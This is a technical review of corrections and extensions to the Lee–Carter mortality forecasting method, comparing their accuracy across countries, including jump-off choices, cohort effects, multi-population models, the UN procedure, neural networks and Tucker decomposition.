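Liu and Yu proposed a more automatic method before COVID-19, with events like the 1918 epidemic in mind. They estimate the drift as the median yearly change instead of the mean, so one or two extreme years have little influence. For the US age-adjusted rate from 2010 to 2021, the mean change is a rise of 1.5 percent a year, while the median is a fall of 0.6 percent. Without the two pandemic years, the median is a fall of 0.8 percent. In their tests the median improved Lee–Carter forecasts, but it corrects only the drift, so a forecast from 2021 would still begin at that year's death rates.

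This is a problem for the jump-off correction, which normally improves short-term forecasts. *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* (2018) found that starting from the last observed rates was most accurate for most of the countries it examined, while starting from an average of several years gave more stable forecasts when new data arrived. With data ending in 2021, even a five-year average would include two pandemic years. Starting from the fitted rates would not avoid the problem, because the index is also high in a year with many deaths.

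Britain's Continuous Mortality Investigation, which produces standard projections for insurers and pension funds, has tried two ways of handling the pandemic years. The 2022 edition of its model gave no weight to data from 2020 and 2021 and a weight of 25 percent to data from 2022. The 2024 edition, published in 2025, replaced these weights with a separate pandemic effect that fades over time. This method uses all the data, but actuaries choose how quickly the effect fades partly by judgment, and a few years of recovery provide little evidence for that choice.

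## Do extra factors, smoothing and other corrections improve the forecasts?

Most corrections to the Lee–Carter method make its forecasts of individual death rates more accurate. Much of the gain comes from two simple changes: fitting the model to recent data and starting the forecasts from the observed death rates. Extra factors and smoothing reduce the errors a little further and make the forecast intervals for single ages more realistic, but they don't reliably improve forecasts of life expectancy.

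### Using only recent data

The original method uses the longest available record, whereas Lee and Miller's version drops the data before 1950. Their version also adjusts the index to match life expectancy, which requires no population counts. According to Booth and Tickle, forecasters had widely adopted this version as the standard Lee–Carter method by 2008.

Booth, Maindonald and Smith found that the index for Australia did not fall in a straight line over 1907–1999, so they let the data determine the first year. For each possible first year, they fit the model and compare two errors:

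ratio = misfit with k on a straight line / misfit with k free

A low ratio means that assuming a constant decline loses little accuracy. They choose a first year with a much lower ratio than the years before it. They also adjust k to fit the number of deaths at each age, not just the total.

With data ending in 1985, Booth and colleagues found that this rule gave first years between 1962 and 1976, depending on the country and sex, so the shortest fitting period was only ten years. A period this short makes a constant b more plausible but the drift less certain. With common shocks of 0.015 a year, as in the earlier worked example, error in the drift adds about 0.10 to the typical error of a 20-year forecast with ten years of data and about 0.04 with 50.

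### Several components and smooth curves

Hyndman and Ullah address two other faults, the single component and the random noise in the death rates. They first smooth each year's log death rates across ages, and then model the smooth curve f as

f(x,t) = a(x) + b₁(x)·k₁(t) + b₂(x)·k₂(t) + … + e(x,t)

Booth and colleagues used six components and found that the exact number mattered little as long as there were enough. Additional components can represent opposite movements at different ages, which a single index cannot.

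Each yearly score needs its own forecast. Booth and colleagues used exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend with more weight on recent years. In their version the trend also fades:

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·trend

If φ is 0.95, a ten-year forecast includes 7.6 yearly steps instead of ten. A random walk with drift would continue at full speed.

If an extra component's score has no clear trend, its forecast stays near its latest value. The component then affects the starting point of the death-rate forecast but hardly affects its slope, much as if it were held constant, as Bell suggested. Some of the gain from extra components may therefore come from correcting the starting point, known as a jump-off correction.

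De Jong and Tickle keep a single index but smooth the age patterns with curves that have fewer parameters than there are ages. *Smoothing, decomposing and forecasting mortality rates* (Camarda and Basellini, 2021) splits mortality into childhood, early-adult and old-age parts and gives each its own smooth Lee–Carter model. In ten populations, this approach captured changes in mortality better than one smooth model for all ages and produced wider intervals.

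### Where the gains came from in ten countries

Booth and colleagues compared these methods on data for men and women in ten countries. They fitted every model to data up to 1985 and forecast 1986–2000. They also tested 24 versions of Lee–Carter, one for each combination of three fitting periods, four ways of treating the index and two starting points. The table gives the average absolute errors for some of these versions and for the two more complex methods.

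| Method | First year of data | Adjustment of k | Starting rates | Error in log death rates | Error in life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lee–Carter | 1900 or 1921 | Total deaths | Fitted | 0.384 | 0.78 |
| Same, new starting point | 1900 or 1921 | Total deaths | Observed | 0.184 | 0.72 |
| Same, shorter period | 1950 | Total deaths | Fitted | 0.187 | 0.85 |
| Lee–Miller | 1950 | Life expectancy | Observed | 0.171 | 0.74 |
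| Booth–Maindonald–Smith | 1962–1976 | Deaths by age | Fitted | 0.157 | 0.53 |
| Same, without adjustment | 1962–1976 | None | Fitted | 0.154 | 0.49 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 1950 | None | Fitted | 0.149 | 0.66 |
| De Jong–Tickle | 1950 | None | Two-year average, smoothed | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Changing only the starting point cuts the original method's error in log death rates by 52 percent, and changing only the fitting period cuts it by 51 percent. The two gains overlap because a model fitted to recent data already matches the last observed rates fairly well.

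Hyndman and Ullah's method reduces the error by another 13 percent compared with Lee and Miller's version. But a single component fitted to the shortest period has an error within about 3 percent of Hyndman and Ullah's, and a smaller error in life expectancy. Even the remaining gain might not come from the extra components, because Hyndman and Ullah's method also smooths the death rates and forecasts the scores differently.

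The four newer methods did not differ statistically significantly in forecasting log death rates, and neither did all five methods in forecasting life expectancy. Every method underestimated men's life expectancy, by an average of 0.6 to 1.0 years. All the forecasts started from 1985, so the success of the shortest fitting period may depend on how steadily mortality fell after that year.

### One-year forecasts in 14 countries

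Shang and colleagues used a rolling-origin test with more countries and ten methods. Several pairs of methods differ in only one or two features, which helps to separate the gains. These are the average absolute errors one year ahead for 1975–2004:

| Method | Log death rates, men | Log death rates, women | Life expectancy, men (years) | Life expectancy, women (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component, full record, fitted start | 0.185 | 0.192 | 1.26 | 1.48 |
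| One component, from 1950, fitted start | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Lee–Miller | 0.128 | 0.156 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, full record | 0.112 | 0.129 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, from 1950 | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, recent years weighted | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Dropping the data before 1950 makes forecasts from single-component models much more accurate, but it barely changes the death-rate errors of Hyndman and Ullah's six-component model. Six components can represent both the old and the new age pattern of decline, so removing the old data helps less.

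The last version in the table reduces the influence of older data gradually. The weights on successive years are proportional to

1, (1 − λ), (1 − λ)², …

starting from the latest year. With λ at 0.05, for example, data from ten years earlier would have 60 percent of the latest year's weight. This version had the smallest errors in death rates in nearly every population one year ahead, but the advantage was gone after ten years.

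Starting forecasts from observed rates, as Lee and Miller's version does, reduced errors in large countries but increased them in smaller ones. For men in the seven countries with more than ten million people, the average error was 0.100 with a single component fitted to data from 1950 onward and 0.071 with Lee and Miller's version. The error rose slightly, from 0.145 to 0.149, in the six countries with roughly four to ten million people, and from 0.328 to 0.407 in Iceland, where the noise in the last year's rates outweighs the jump-off error. Hyndman and Ullah's method, also fitted to data from 1950 onward, had errors of 0.064, 0.122 and 0.350 in the same groups, so its absolute advantage over Lee and Miller's version was greatest where the data were noisiest.

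Most of this noise cancels out when death rates are combined into life expectancy. This helps explain why Lee and Miller's version had the smallest average errors in life expectancy despite its larger errors in death rates.

Shang and colleagues tested an even simpler method, fitting a random walk with drift directly to life expectancy. For men, its one-year-ahead errors averaged 0.22 years, compared with 0.24 for Lee and Miller's version. Ten years ahead, Lee and Miller's forecasts for men were too low by an average of 1.1 years, and the direct forecasts based on data from 1950 onward were too low by 0.4. For women ten years ahead, the direct forecasts were too high by 0.8 years, while the weighted Hyndman–Ullah forecasts were too low by 0.4. However, the direct method does not forecast death rates by age.

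### Better intervals for single ages

The extra components made a larger difference to the intervals. With one component, Shang and colleagues calculate the variance of the forecast error as

b_x²·(variance of the forecast of k) + residual variance at age x

Hyndman and Ullah's method sums the first term over all six components and includes the uncertainty in the smoothed average profile. It also separates the noise in observed death rates from the errors in fitting the smooth curves.

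Intervals meant to contain 80 percent of men's death rates one year ahead contained 24 percent with the original Lee–Carter method, 22 percent with Lee and Miller's version, 56 percent with Hyndman and Ullah's method, and 69 percent with the weighted version. Results for women were similar, except that the original method's intervals contained only 16 percent.

Restricting Hyndman and Ullah's data to 1950 onward slightly improved the point forecasts but lowered coverage for men from 56 to 34 percent. The weighted version's intervals for life expectancy, in contrast, were too wide in every population and contained nearly every outcome.

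### Accuracy or stability

Some pension systems need forecasts that are stable as well as accurate. In Finland and the Netherlands, pension rules depend on forecast life expectancy, so a forecast that jumps with each new year of data can change people's retirement plans.

*Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* tested six starting points for Lee–Carter forecasts in eight Western European countries. The data began in 1960 and ended in successive years from 2005 to 2014. The outcome was remaining life expectancy at 65 for men and women combined. To measure instability, the study took the forecast for 2020 and calculated the standard deviation of its changes as each year of data was added. The averages, in years of life expectancy, were:

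| Starting rates | Error one year ahead | Error five years ahead | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Last observed | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average of last two years | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average of last three years | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average of last five years | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Starting the forecasts from an average of the last two years makes them more than a third more stable than starting from the last year alone, and only slightly less accurate. Longer averages add little stability and have larger errors. The study sets the index to zero at the midpoint of the averaged years and continues the trend from there, so averaging does not by itself make the forecasts lag. They do lag when mortality has recently fallen faster than the model's drift, as it had in the United Kingdom. There, the one-year error was 0.13 years when the forecast started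 from the last observed rates, 0.28 when it started from the five-year average and 0.56 when it started from the fitted rates.

In Belgium, the model fitted recent death rates at older ages almost perfectly on average, and starting from the fitted rates gave the best one-year forecasts. The choice of starting point also mattered less with three principal components. This supports the idea that extra components partly correct jump-off error, the gap between fitted and observed rates in the last year of data.

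The study suggests combining two forecasts, using the one with the most accurate starting point for the first year and moving gradually to the most stable one by about the fifth. But its tests extend only five years ahead and cover a period when mortality was fairly regular.

### Modeling the number of deaths

The singular value decomposition makes no allowance for the greater noise in death rates based on few deaths. Brouhns, Denuit and Vermunt therefore model the number of deaths instead of the log death rate:

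D(x,t) ~ Poisson(N(x,t)·exp(a_x + b_x·k_t))

N is again the number of person-years, and the Poisson distribution describes how a count varies when events happen independently. They choose the parameters that make the observed numbers of deaths most probable. For the index in each year, this leads to the condition

Σ b_x·[D(x,t) − fitted deaths(x,t)] = 0

where the sum runs over all ages. Ages with many deaths therefore have more influence. If b is the same at every age, the fitted total equals the actual number of deaths. In general the two totals are close, so there is less need for Lee and Carter's second stage. Booth and Tickle trace this approach to work by Wilmoth in 1993.

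More appropriate weights do not necessarily improve point forecasts. Booth, Maindonald and Smith's adjustment uses the same Poisson distribution to re-estimate k but leaves a and b unchanged. When Booth and colleagues tested it using data from 1950 and starting the forecasts from observed rates, the average error in log death rates was 0.171 with or without the adjustment. A full Poisson model might do better because it also re-estimates b.

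The Poisson distribution requires the variance of the number of deaths to equal its expected value, but real counts usually vary more than this because people of the same age differ in income, smoking and health. *Bayesian mortality forecasting with a Conway–Maxwell–Poisson specification* (Wong and Valdez, 2026) examined deaths of men aged 0–99 in England and Wales from 1961 to 2002. If the Poisson Lee–Carter model were correct, about 5 percent of the combinations of age and year should have fitted poorly by the paper's criterion, but 27 percent did.

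One Bayesian model replaces the Poisson with a distribution that has an extra parameter ν, which makes the variance approximately the expected number of deaths divided by ν. The model estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter, including ν, and carries that uncertainty into the forecasts. The average estimate of ν was 0.24, which makes the variance about 4.2 times as large as under the Poisson. With 10,000 expected deaths, the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 205. *Unifying mortality forecasting model* also uses this distribution.

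### Birth cohorts

Some of this extra variation was not random. Wong and Valdez found that the poor fits were concentrated among infants and people born around 1920. A model with only age and year cannot follow a generation as it grows older. Renshaw and Haberman therefore add a term for the year of birth, t − x:

log m(x,t) = a_x + b_x·k_t + c_x·g(t − x)

Here g is the cohort effect, and c_x is the sensitivity to it at age x. Wong and Valdez use a simpler version in which c_x is 1 at every age.

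Age, calendar-year and cohort effects are hard to separate because the year of birth is the calendar year minus age. If b is the same at all ages, a cohort effect that falls by 1 percent with each year of birth gives the same death rates as a 1 percent fall per calendar year plus a 1 percent rise per year of age. Wong and Valdez avoid this ambiguity by requiring the cohort effects to have no linear or quadratic trend.

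Forecasts also depend on the cohort effects of generations with little or no data. With data up to 2020, a forecast for 60-year-olds in 2040 uses a cohort effect estimated from deaths in their generation before about age 40. Everyone under 20 in 2040 was born after the data end, so the forecaster has to predict their cohort effects.

Booth and Tickle report a test by the Continuous Mortality Investigation in which ordinary Lee–Carter forecasts for Britain quickly became outdated, partly because they lacked cohort effects. At the time, researchers had not fully tested how much the cohort model's results depended on the ages or years in the data.

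Wong and Valdez compared forecasts for 2003–2021 from models with and without cohort effects. They scored the forecast distributions in two ways, and lower is better for both. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the distribution is from the outcome, in numbers of deaths. The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual number of deaths.

| Model | Poor fits, 1961–2002 | CRPS | Log score |
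|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 27% | 236 | 10.8 |
| Conway–Maxwell–Poisson | 4% | 228 | 7.2 |
| Poisson with cohorts | 11% | 154 | 15.6 |
| Conway–Maxwell–Poisson with cohorts | 4% | 152 | 9.0 |

Cohort effects reduced the CRPS by about a third but made the log score worse. The more flexible distribution reduced the CRPS by at most 3 percent but substantially improved the log score. The typical probability given to the actual number of deaths was about a sixth as high in the last row as in the second.

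A likely explanation is that the cohort models' forecasts were closer to the actual deaths, but their narrower intervals gave very little probability to death counts far from the forecast. With cohort effects, the model no longer treated differences between generations as noise, so the estimated variance was only 1.7 times the expected number of deaths. The test includes 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic caused unusually many deaths.

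These results come from one country, one sex and a single starting year. Cohort effects are also unusually clear in Britain, so including them may help less elsewhere.

### Letting the age sensitivities change

Li, Lee and Gerland address the fixed pattern of decline by gradually replacing the estimated b values with a target pattern B:

b_x(t) = (1 − w)·b_x + w·B_x

Bohk-Ewald and colleagues explain that the weight w is zero until forecast life expectancy reaches 80 years and rises to 1 at 102. The target is the same at all ages up to 64 and declines gradually after that. This moves some of the expected improvement from younger to older ages.

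The method takes life expectancy from an ordinary Lee–Carter forecast and changes only the death rates behind it, so it cannot correct a life expectancy forecast that is too low. In the comparison of Italy, Japan and Denmark described earlier, the method modestly improved forecasts of lifespan disparity.

The target pattern is a matter of judgment. *Managing Mortality and Aging Risks with a Time-Varying Lee–Carter Model* instead estimates separate b values for every year, giving nearby years the most weight. It then forecasts them with a model in which they eventually become equal at all ages. Past data determine how fast this happens, but the eventual equality is still an assumption. Once the b values are equal, death rates fall each year by the same percentage at every age and stop diverging.

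The study fitted its models to data for 1950–2000 in 15 countries and forecast 2001–2019. The model with changing b values had an average RMSE of 0.220 for log death rates, about 15 percent lower than Lee–Carter's 0.258. It was more accurate than Lee–Carter in every country except the United Kingdom. Booth, Maindonald and Smith's version had an average error of 0.261, no better than Lee–Carter's. Lee–Carter was also fitted only to data from 1950 onward, so it already had much of the benefit of a shorter fitting period. None of the forecasts started directly from observed rates, so part of the 15 percent reduction may again reflect a better starting point.

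The formula also has a side effect in long forecasts, because it multiplies the entire index, not just its future changes, by the new b values. When these values become equal, the differences between ages return to those in the average age profile, a_x. In the earlier example with three US age groups, the infant death rate was 24 percent of the rate at ages 70–74 in 2000, but in the average profile it is 37 percent. The forecast would therefore eventually reverse some of the past improvement in infant mortality relative to ages 70–74.

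For Sweden, the study forecasts a life expectancy in 2100 of 94.6 years with changing b values and 90.1 with Lee–Carter. Most of the difference comes from faster improvement at old ages, and much of it depends on the assumption that the pace of improvement will become equal at all ages. The 19-year test supports letting b change, but it is too short to establish whether that assumption is right.

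## Do factors shared across countries, or learned by neural networks, forecast better?

Sharing a factor between countries, or between men and women, stops their forecasts from drifting apart and often makes them more accurate. It is less clear whether neural networks and other flexible models bring any further improvement, because most of them also learn from more populations than an ordinary Lee–Carter model does. A 2026 method that compresses age, sex, country and year together predicted life expectancy more accurately than Lee–Carter at horizons beyond 25 years, but its average error over all horizons was larger.

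### Why separate forecasts drift apart

Forecasters usually fit the Lee–Carter method to one country at a time, and often to men and women separately. Each population i then has its own age sensitivities and its own drift d. In the forecast, the ratio between the death rates of populations i and j at age x changes every year by the factor

exp(b_x,i·d_i − b_x,j·d_j)

Unless the two products are exactly equal, the ratio eventually grows without limit or shrinks to zero.

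Men have higher death rates than women, but *Multipopulation mortality modelling and forecasting* points out that independent forecasts can become implausible if men's rates improve faster. Suppose men's death rate at some age is 1.5 times women's and falls by 2 percent a year, while women's falls by 1.5 percent. Men's forecast death rate drops below women's after about 80 years.

Forecasts for two countries can diverge even if their true trends are the same. With 50 years of data and yearly shocks of 0.015, the estimated drift has a standard error of about 0.0021. If the two countries' shocks are unrelated, their estimated drifts typically differ by 0.003 a year, which after 50 years puts one country's forecast about 16 percent above the other's by chance.

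Dengsoe and Jarner (2010) found that random-walk models fitted separately to each industrialized country gave diverging projections, which they thought highly implausible given how similar the countries' mortality had been. They used Lee–Carter to demonstrate the problem but said it affects many other models too. It would also affect a separate random walk for every age in every country.

### A common factor and a temporary deviation

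In 2005 Li and Lee extended the Lee–Carter model to a group of populations:

log m(x,t,i) = B_x·K_t + a_x,i + b_x,i·k_t,i + e(x,t,i)

B and K are the age sensitivity and mortality index of the whole group, so they have no subscript i. Population i has its own average age profile, a, and its own deviation from the common trend, b times k.

To estimate the model, a forecaster subtracts each population's average profile and applies the singular value decomposition to the whole group, which gives B and K. A second decomposition, applied to each population's residuals, gives that population's b and k. The common index K follows a random walk with drift, as in the original method. The deviation k follows a process without a lasting trend, typically an autoregression that returns to its average.

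Suppose a country's death rate at some age is now 10 percent below the level implied by the common factor and the country's average profile, and φ is 0.95. The deviation shrinks to 6 percent after ten years and to less than 1 percent after 50. If the common factor lowers the log death rate by 0.15 over the first ten years, the country's log death rate falls by only about 0.11, because its deviation shrinks over the same period.

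*Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*, which applies such methods outside the usual rich countries, similarly notes that the Li–Lee model can preserve differences in trends for a while, but that death rates in the group eventually keep a constant ratio to each other. Demographers call such forecasts coherent. De Araújo, Gormley and Murphy's *Clustering Country-Level All-Cause Mortality Data* (2025) formally defines coherence as the ratio of two countries' death rates at the same age, m(x,t,i)/m(x,t,j), approaching a positive constant as t increases.

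If the deviations return to zero, countries differ only by the constant, so the ratio between their death rates returns to its average over the fitting period. A country that has steadily overtaken its neighbors would therefore fall back in the forecast, because that average includes the years when it was behind. Modeling k as a random walk without drift would keep the ratio at today's level. Neither version stops death rates at different ages from diverging, because the common factor still has a fixed age pattern.

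Hyndman, Booth and Yasmeen's related product–ratio method forecasts death rates for men and women together. It forecasts the geometric mean of the two rates and the ratio of each rate to that mean, and requires the ratios to level off. Its forecasts were much more accurate than independent forecasts for men and slightly less accurate for women. *Coherent mortality forecasting by the weighted multilevel functional principal component approach* (2019) tested another coherent model on both sexes in nine developed countries and found it more accurate overall than either independent forecasts or the product–ratio method. Both models link the sexes using principal components, without a neural network.

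### Which countries to put together

A common factor is useful only if the populations share a trend. De Araújo and colleagues reviewed 27 papers that group countries into clusters with similar mortality, often to choose which countries to forecast together. Forecasts that used clusters were generally more accurate than those from single-country models. A division between Eastern and Western Europe appeared repeatedly, whatever the clustering method.

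A model that held the ratios between all European countries' death rates constant would thus assume that this division will stop changing. Perla and Scognamiglio argued that full coherence is too strong a requirement for many countries at once, so their 2022 neural network avoids the assumption by making forecasts coherent only within subsets of countries.

De Araújo and colleagues also found that few studies had evaluated the quality of the clusters, and that most used data from rich countries. If the clusters are based on the whole record, a test forecast from 1990 also uses information about which countries stayed similar after that year.

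### How the United Nations combines two models

The United Nations forecasts mortality for 237 countries and areas, most of which lack the long records that Lee–Carter needs. The methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes a procedure that forecasts life expectancy first and death rates by age afterwards:

1. A model of women's life expectancy makes each year's gain depend on the level already reached. Gains are small at first, larger in the middle of the transition to low mortality, and smaller again at high levels. Every country has its own version of this curve, but the model estimates all the curves together, so countries with little data rely more on the others.
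2. A second model forecasts the gap between women and men. The gap tends to narrow once women's life expectancy reaches about 75 years, and stays roughly constant above 86. Subtracting it from women's life expectancy gives men's.
3. A third model finds death rates by age that produce the forecast life expectancy.

Only 25 countries get their age patterns from Lee–Carter, using the version that gradually moves improvement from younger to older ages. The average profile comes from 2015–2019. For each future year, the procedure finds the k that gives the life expectancy from the first two steps, whereas in an ordinary Lee–Carter forecast k determines life expectancy. Here k has no drift of its own, and the method only distributes a given improvement across ages.

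For another 204 countries, the Population Division bases the age pattern of improvement on the typical experience of countries at the same level of life expectancy. For the remaining eight, it uses standard model life tables. It also constrains death rates below age 60 where necessary, so that men's and women's rates don't cross implausibly.

Judgment strongly affects the long-run forecasts. The model limits the eventual gain in women's life expectancy to about 1.25 years per decade, based on how fast the maximum age at death has risen in countries such as Sweden and Norway. The UN Population Division also adjusted the results for 80 countries or areas, 56 because projected life expectancy seemed too high and 24, including Japan and the Netherlands, because it seemed too low. The forecasts are therefore not a pure test of the statistical models.

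### Small populations

Averaging over ages removes much of the chance variation in death rates, and a larger population that contains or resembles the small one offers another source of data. Lindholm and Pittarello (2026), in *Forecasting sub-population mortality using credibility theory*, adapt a method that insurers have long used to set premiums for groups with few claims. They assume that deaths in the small population follow

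D(x,t) ~ Poisson(N(x,t)·Θ_x·μ(x,t))

where N is the number of person-years, μ is the death rate in the larger population, and Θ is a factor for that age in the small population. Θ averages 1 across small populations and doesn't change over time.

The obvious estimate of Θ is the observed number of deaths divided by the number expected at the larger population's rates. With few deaths this is unreliable, so the forecast is a weighted average of the larger population's rate and the same rate multiplied by the estimate. Treating the person-years as known, the assumptions give the estimate a weight of

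Z = V·E / (1 + V·E)

where E is the expected number of deaths over all past years and V is the variance of Θ.

For example, suppose that Θ has a standard deviation of 0.2 and that 30 percent more people died than expected. If the forecast for the larger population is 5 deaths per 1,000 person-years, the forecasts for small populations of different sizes are:

| Expected deaths in the data | Weight on own experience | Forecast per 1,000 |
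|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 80% | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 6.5 |

With 10 expected deaths, chance alone typically produces a deviation of 32 percent, so an excess of 30 percent is weak evidence that the underlying death rate is higher. An estimate based only on the small population's own data would be 6.5 in all three cases.

Li and Lee's model also estimates a separate time trend for each small population, but Lindholm and Pittarello leave this out because they don't think such populations have enough data. The small population therefore follows the larger one's trend exactly, which guarantees coherence but is wrong if, say, a region's economy is collapsing. In tests on simulated populations, the method was a compromise between ignoring the small population's experience and relying on it completely. How well it forecasts real regions depends on how stable their Θ is.

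The method works with any forecast for the larger population. Lindholm and Pittarello use factor models, but a random walk for each age would also work, because the formula treats each age separately. So a forecaster can pool populations without reducing the ages to a common factor.

### Replacing the product with a flexible function

In the Lee–Carter model, age and year interact only through the product b_x·k_t. A neural network replaces the whole right-hand side with a function that it learns from the data:

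log m(x,t,i) = f(x, t, i)

The network represents each age and each country by a short list of numbers. It takes weighted sums of these numbers and the year, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this in further layers to produce a log death rate. Training adjusts the weights and the lists to reduce the errors. The age pattern of improvement can change over time, or differ between countries, without anyone specifying how.

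The best-known early neural network version is Richman and Wüthrich's 2021 extension of Lee–Carter to many populations. They fitted a single network to death rates since 1950 from all countries in the Human Mortality Database, and its forecasts for later years compared well with those of established models. *A brief review of deep learning methods in mortality forecasting* gives the usual reason for using neural networks, which is that Lee–Carter models don't capture nonlinear trends, cohort effects and differences between populations well.

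However flexibly a neural network fits the data, its forecasts beyond them depend on the type of curve it is built from. This is often the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose the log death rate follows −tanh(0.02·t), with data from t = −25 to t = 25. Over those 50 years it falls by 0.92 and stays within about 0.014 of a straight line. Over the next 50 years it falls by only 0.44. This slowdown isn't apparent in the data and comes entirely from the choice of curve. Networks built from straight segments eventually forecast a straight line, with a slope that depends on the last segments they fitted.

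*Mortality forecasting via multi task neural networks* names two advantages of networks: they don't require the forecaster to specify how age and year interact, and they can learn from several populations at once. These are separate advantages, and only the first needs a flexible function:

| | One population | Several populations |
|---|---|---|
| Products of age and time terms | Lee–Carter | Li and Lee |
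| Flexible function | Network for one country | Richman and Wüthrich |

Richman and Wüthrich's network differs from Lee–Carter both in allowing for nonlinear patterns in mortality and in using data from 40 countries instead of one. If the network forecasts better, either difference might be the reason.

Scognamiglio (2022), in *Calibrating the Lee-Carter and the Poisson Lee-Carter Models via Neural Networks*, comes closer to separating the effect of pooling populations from the effect of a more flexible equation. The networks reproduce the Lee–Carter equation for every population but estimate all the parameters jointly, so any improvement over separate Lee–Carter models must come from the joint estimation. Scognamiglio reported smoother parameters, particularly for small countries, and more accurate forecasts. This suggests that pooling accounts for at least part of the success of larger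 networks.

### Boosting the Li–Lee model

Gradient boosting builds a model in rounds. The first round fits a simple model, and each later round fits another to the errors that remain. The forecast adds up these models, each multiplied by a small number called the learning rate so that no single round has too much influence. The simple models are usually decision trees, but *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (Miao, Li and Chen, 2025) uses the Li–Lee model.

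Miao and colleagues use weekly death rates in 30 countries from 2015 to 2019, for ages 15–64, 65–74, 75–84 and 85 and over. Weekly rates are strongly seasonal, with a peak in winter and sometimes a smaller one in summer heat. They add sine and cosine terms to the forecasts of the time indices to reproduce this pattern. For Australia and New Zealand, they invert the death rates so that the winter peaks coincide with those in the north. The rounds stop when the remaining errors look random or fall below a threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

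The boosted model fitted the data better and forecast more accurately than the benchmark models. Clustering the countries first, by trend or by the strength of their seasonal patterns, made little difference.

The gain probably arises because one common component and one country component can't represent both the seasons and the trend, and further rounds of boosting pick up what they miss. Nonlinearity is a doubtful explanation, because each round adds products of an age pattern and a time index to the log death rate, so the final model is a Li–Lee model with many components, estimated in stages. Pooling more countries is also an unlikely explanation when the comparison is with an unboosted Li–Lee model, which would use the same 30 countries.

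The result also has limited relevance to long forecasts by age. Five years of weekly data provide 260 observations of each series but very little information about long-term trends, and the data end before the pandemic. With only four age groups, compressing the ages is hardly necessary. The natural simple baseline would be a trend and a seasonal curve fitted separately to each of the 120 series, and there are easily enough data for that.

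Li and colleagues had earlier applied boosting to the ordinary Lee–Carter model for annual death rates in US states, with a penalty that pulls the results for neighboring states closer together. Miao and colleagues dropped that penalty because distance is a poor guide to similarity when countries lie in different hemispheres.

### Compressing age, sex, country and year together

The singular value decomposition works on a table with two dimensions. A Tucker decomposition does something similar for an array with more dimensions. It finds a set of patterns for each dimension and a core array that contains the weight of every combination of patterns. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) applies it to the log odds of dying, arranged by 2 sexes, 110 ages, 48 countries and 274 years, with many gaps where countries have no data.

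The forecast then has four steps:

1. Describe each country and year by 84 weights, and reduce these to five principal component scores. The first score tracks the general level of mortality and accounts for 92 percent of the variation, and all five account for 97 percent.
2. Move the first score forward at the average speed of countries at the same level of mortality, with more weight on recent years.
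3. Move the other four scores from the country's present values toward the typical values for the new level. Half of the difference disappears in 12 to 32 years, depending on the score.
4. Convert the five scores back into probabilities of dying at every age for both sexes.

As in the United Nations procedure, the pace of decline depends on the level of mortality rather than the calendar year. The first two scores changed almost in proportion to each other, with a correlation of −0.92, so Clark describes the decline of mortality as a flow along a single path. Blending in the country's own recent pace changed the average error by only a few hundredths of a year, and Clark left it out of the final version.

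Clark tested forecasts of up to 50 years, leaving out each country in turn when estimating the typical path. The comparison covers 9,507 forecasts of life expectancy. The alternatives were Lee–Carter, Hyndman and Ullah's method with six components, and Clark's own reconstruction of the United Nations procedure. These are the average absolute errors and the average bias, in years:

| Method | All horizons | 1–5 years ahead | 26–50 years ahead | Bias |
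|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker flow | 4.10 | 2.98 | 5.01 | +1.1 |
| Lee–Carter | 3.82 | 1.47 | 6.01 | −3.2 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 4.09 | 1.09 | 6.79 | −3.5 |
| UN-style procedure | 4.76 | 1.10 | 7.13 | +3.3 |

Lee–Carter had the smallest error overall. The new method was the worst for forecasts up to five years ahead, but it became more accurate than Lee–Carter at about 12 years ahead, and its error was 17 percent smaller at 26–50 years ahead. Its low bias is the most impressive result. Clark suggests that the older methods were too pessimistic because the decline in mortality slowed, but a slowdown should have made their forecasts of life expectancy too high. A faster decline than in the past would explain the bias better, and most earlier tests of Lee–Carter found one.

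The comparison somewhat favors the typical path, which comes from the other 47 countries in all available years, including years after the start of the forecast. Clark limits how far back the data on speed go but sets no time limit on the data for the typical age patterns. A forecast for one country from 1970 can therefore use age patterns that other countries reached only decades later, which no forecaster in 1970 could have done. Lee–Carter used only the country's own past. It also started from the fitted death rates, which explains some of its error in the first few years but not much of its error after 26 years.

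Because the method ignores the country's own pace, its advantage in long forecasts must come from the other countries' experience, from the link between pace and level, or from both. A test against the Li–Lee model could have separated these explanations, because that model pools countries without making pace depend on level, but Clark's benchmarks don't include it. They also leave out the random walk fitted directly to life expectancy, which did surprisingly well in Shang and colleagues' comparison.

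For death rates by age, Clark compares the Tucker method only with the UN-style procedure. Across 1.66 million forecasts, with more weight on ages that more people survive to, the average error in the log death rate was 0.42 for the Tucker method and 1.14 for the UN-style procedure. The gap was largest for forecasts one to five years ahead, where the errors were 0.23 and 1.29.

An average error of 1.29 means the forecast is typically off by a factor of 3.6 within five years. The original Lee–Carter method had an average error of 0.38 in Booth and colleagues' 15-year test. Clark attributes this large error to the step that converts life expectancy into death rates. But when the reconstructed procedure was given the correct life expectancy in a check on six countries, its average error was only 0.094, so the conversion alone is unlikely to be responsible. Something else in the benchmark may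 have gone wrong, and the result is weak evidence against the actual United Nations forecasts.

Clark left Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah out of the comparison by age because they are designed for single populations. But both methods produce death rates at every age, and both had already been used to forecast life expectancy for the same countries and years. Reporting their errors by age, along with those of a separate random walk for each age, would show whether compressing all four dimensions improves on much simpler forecasts.
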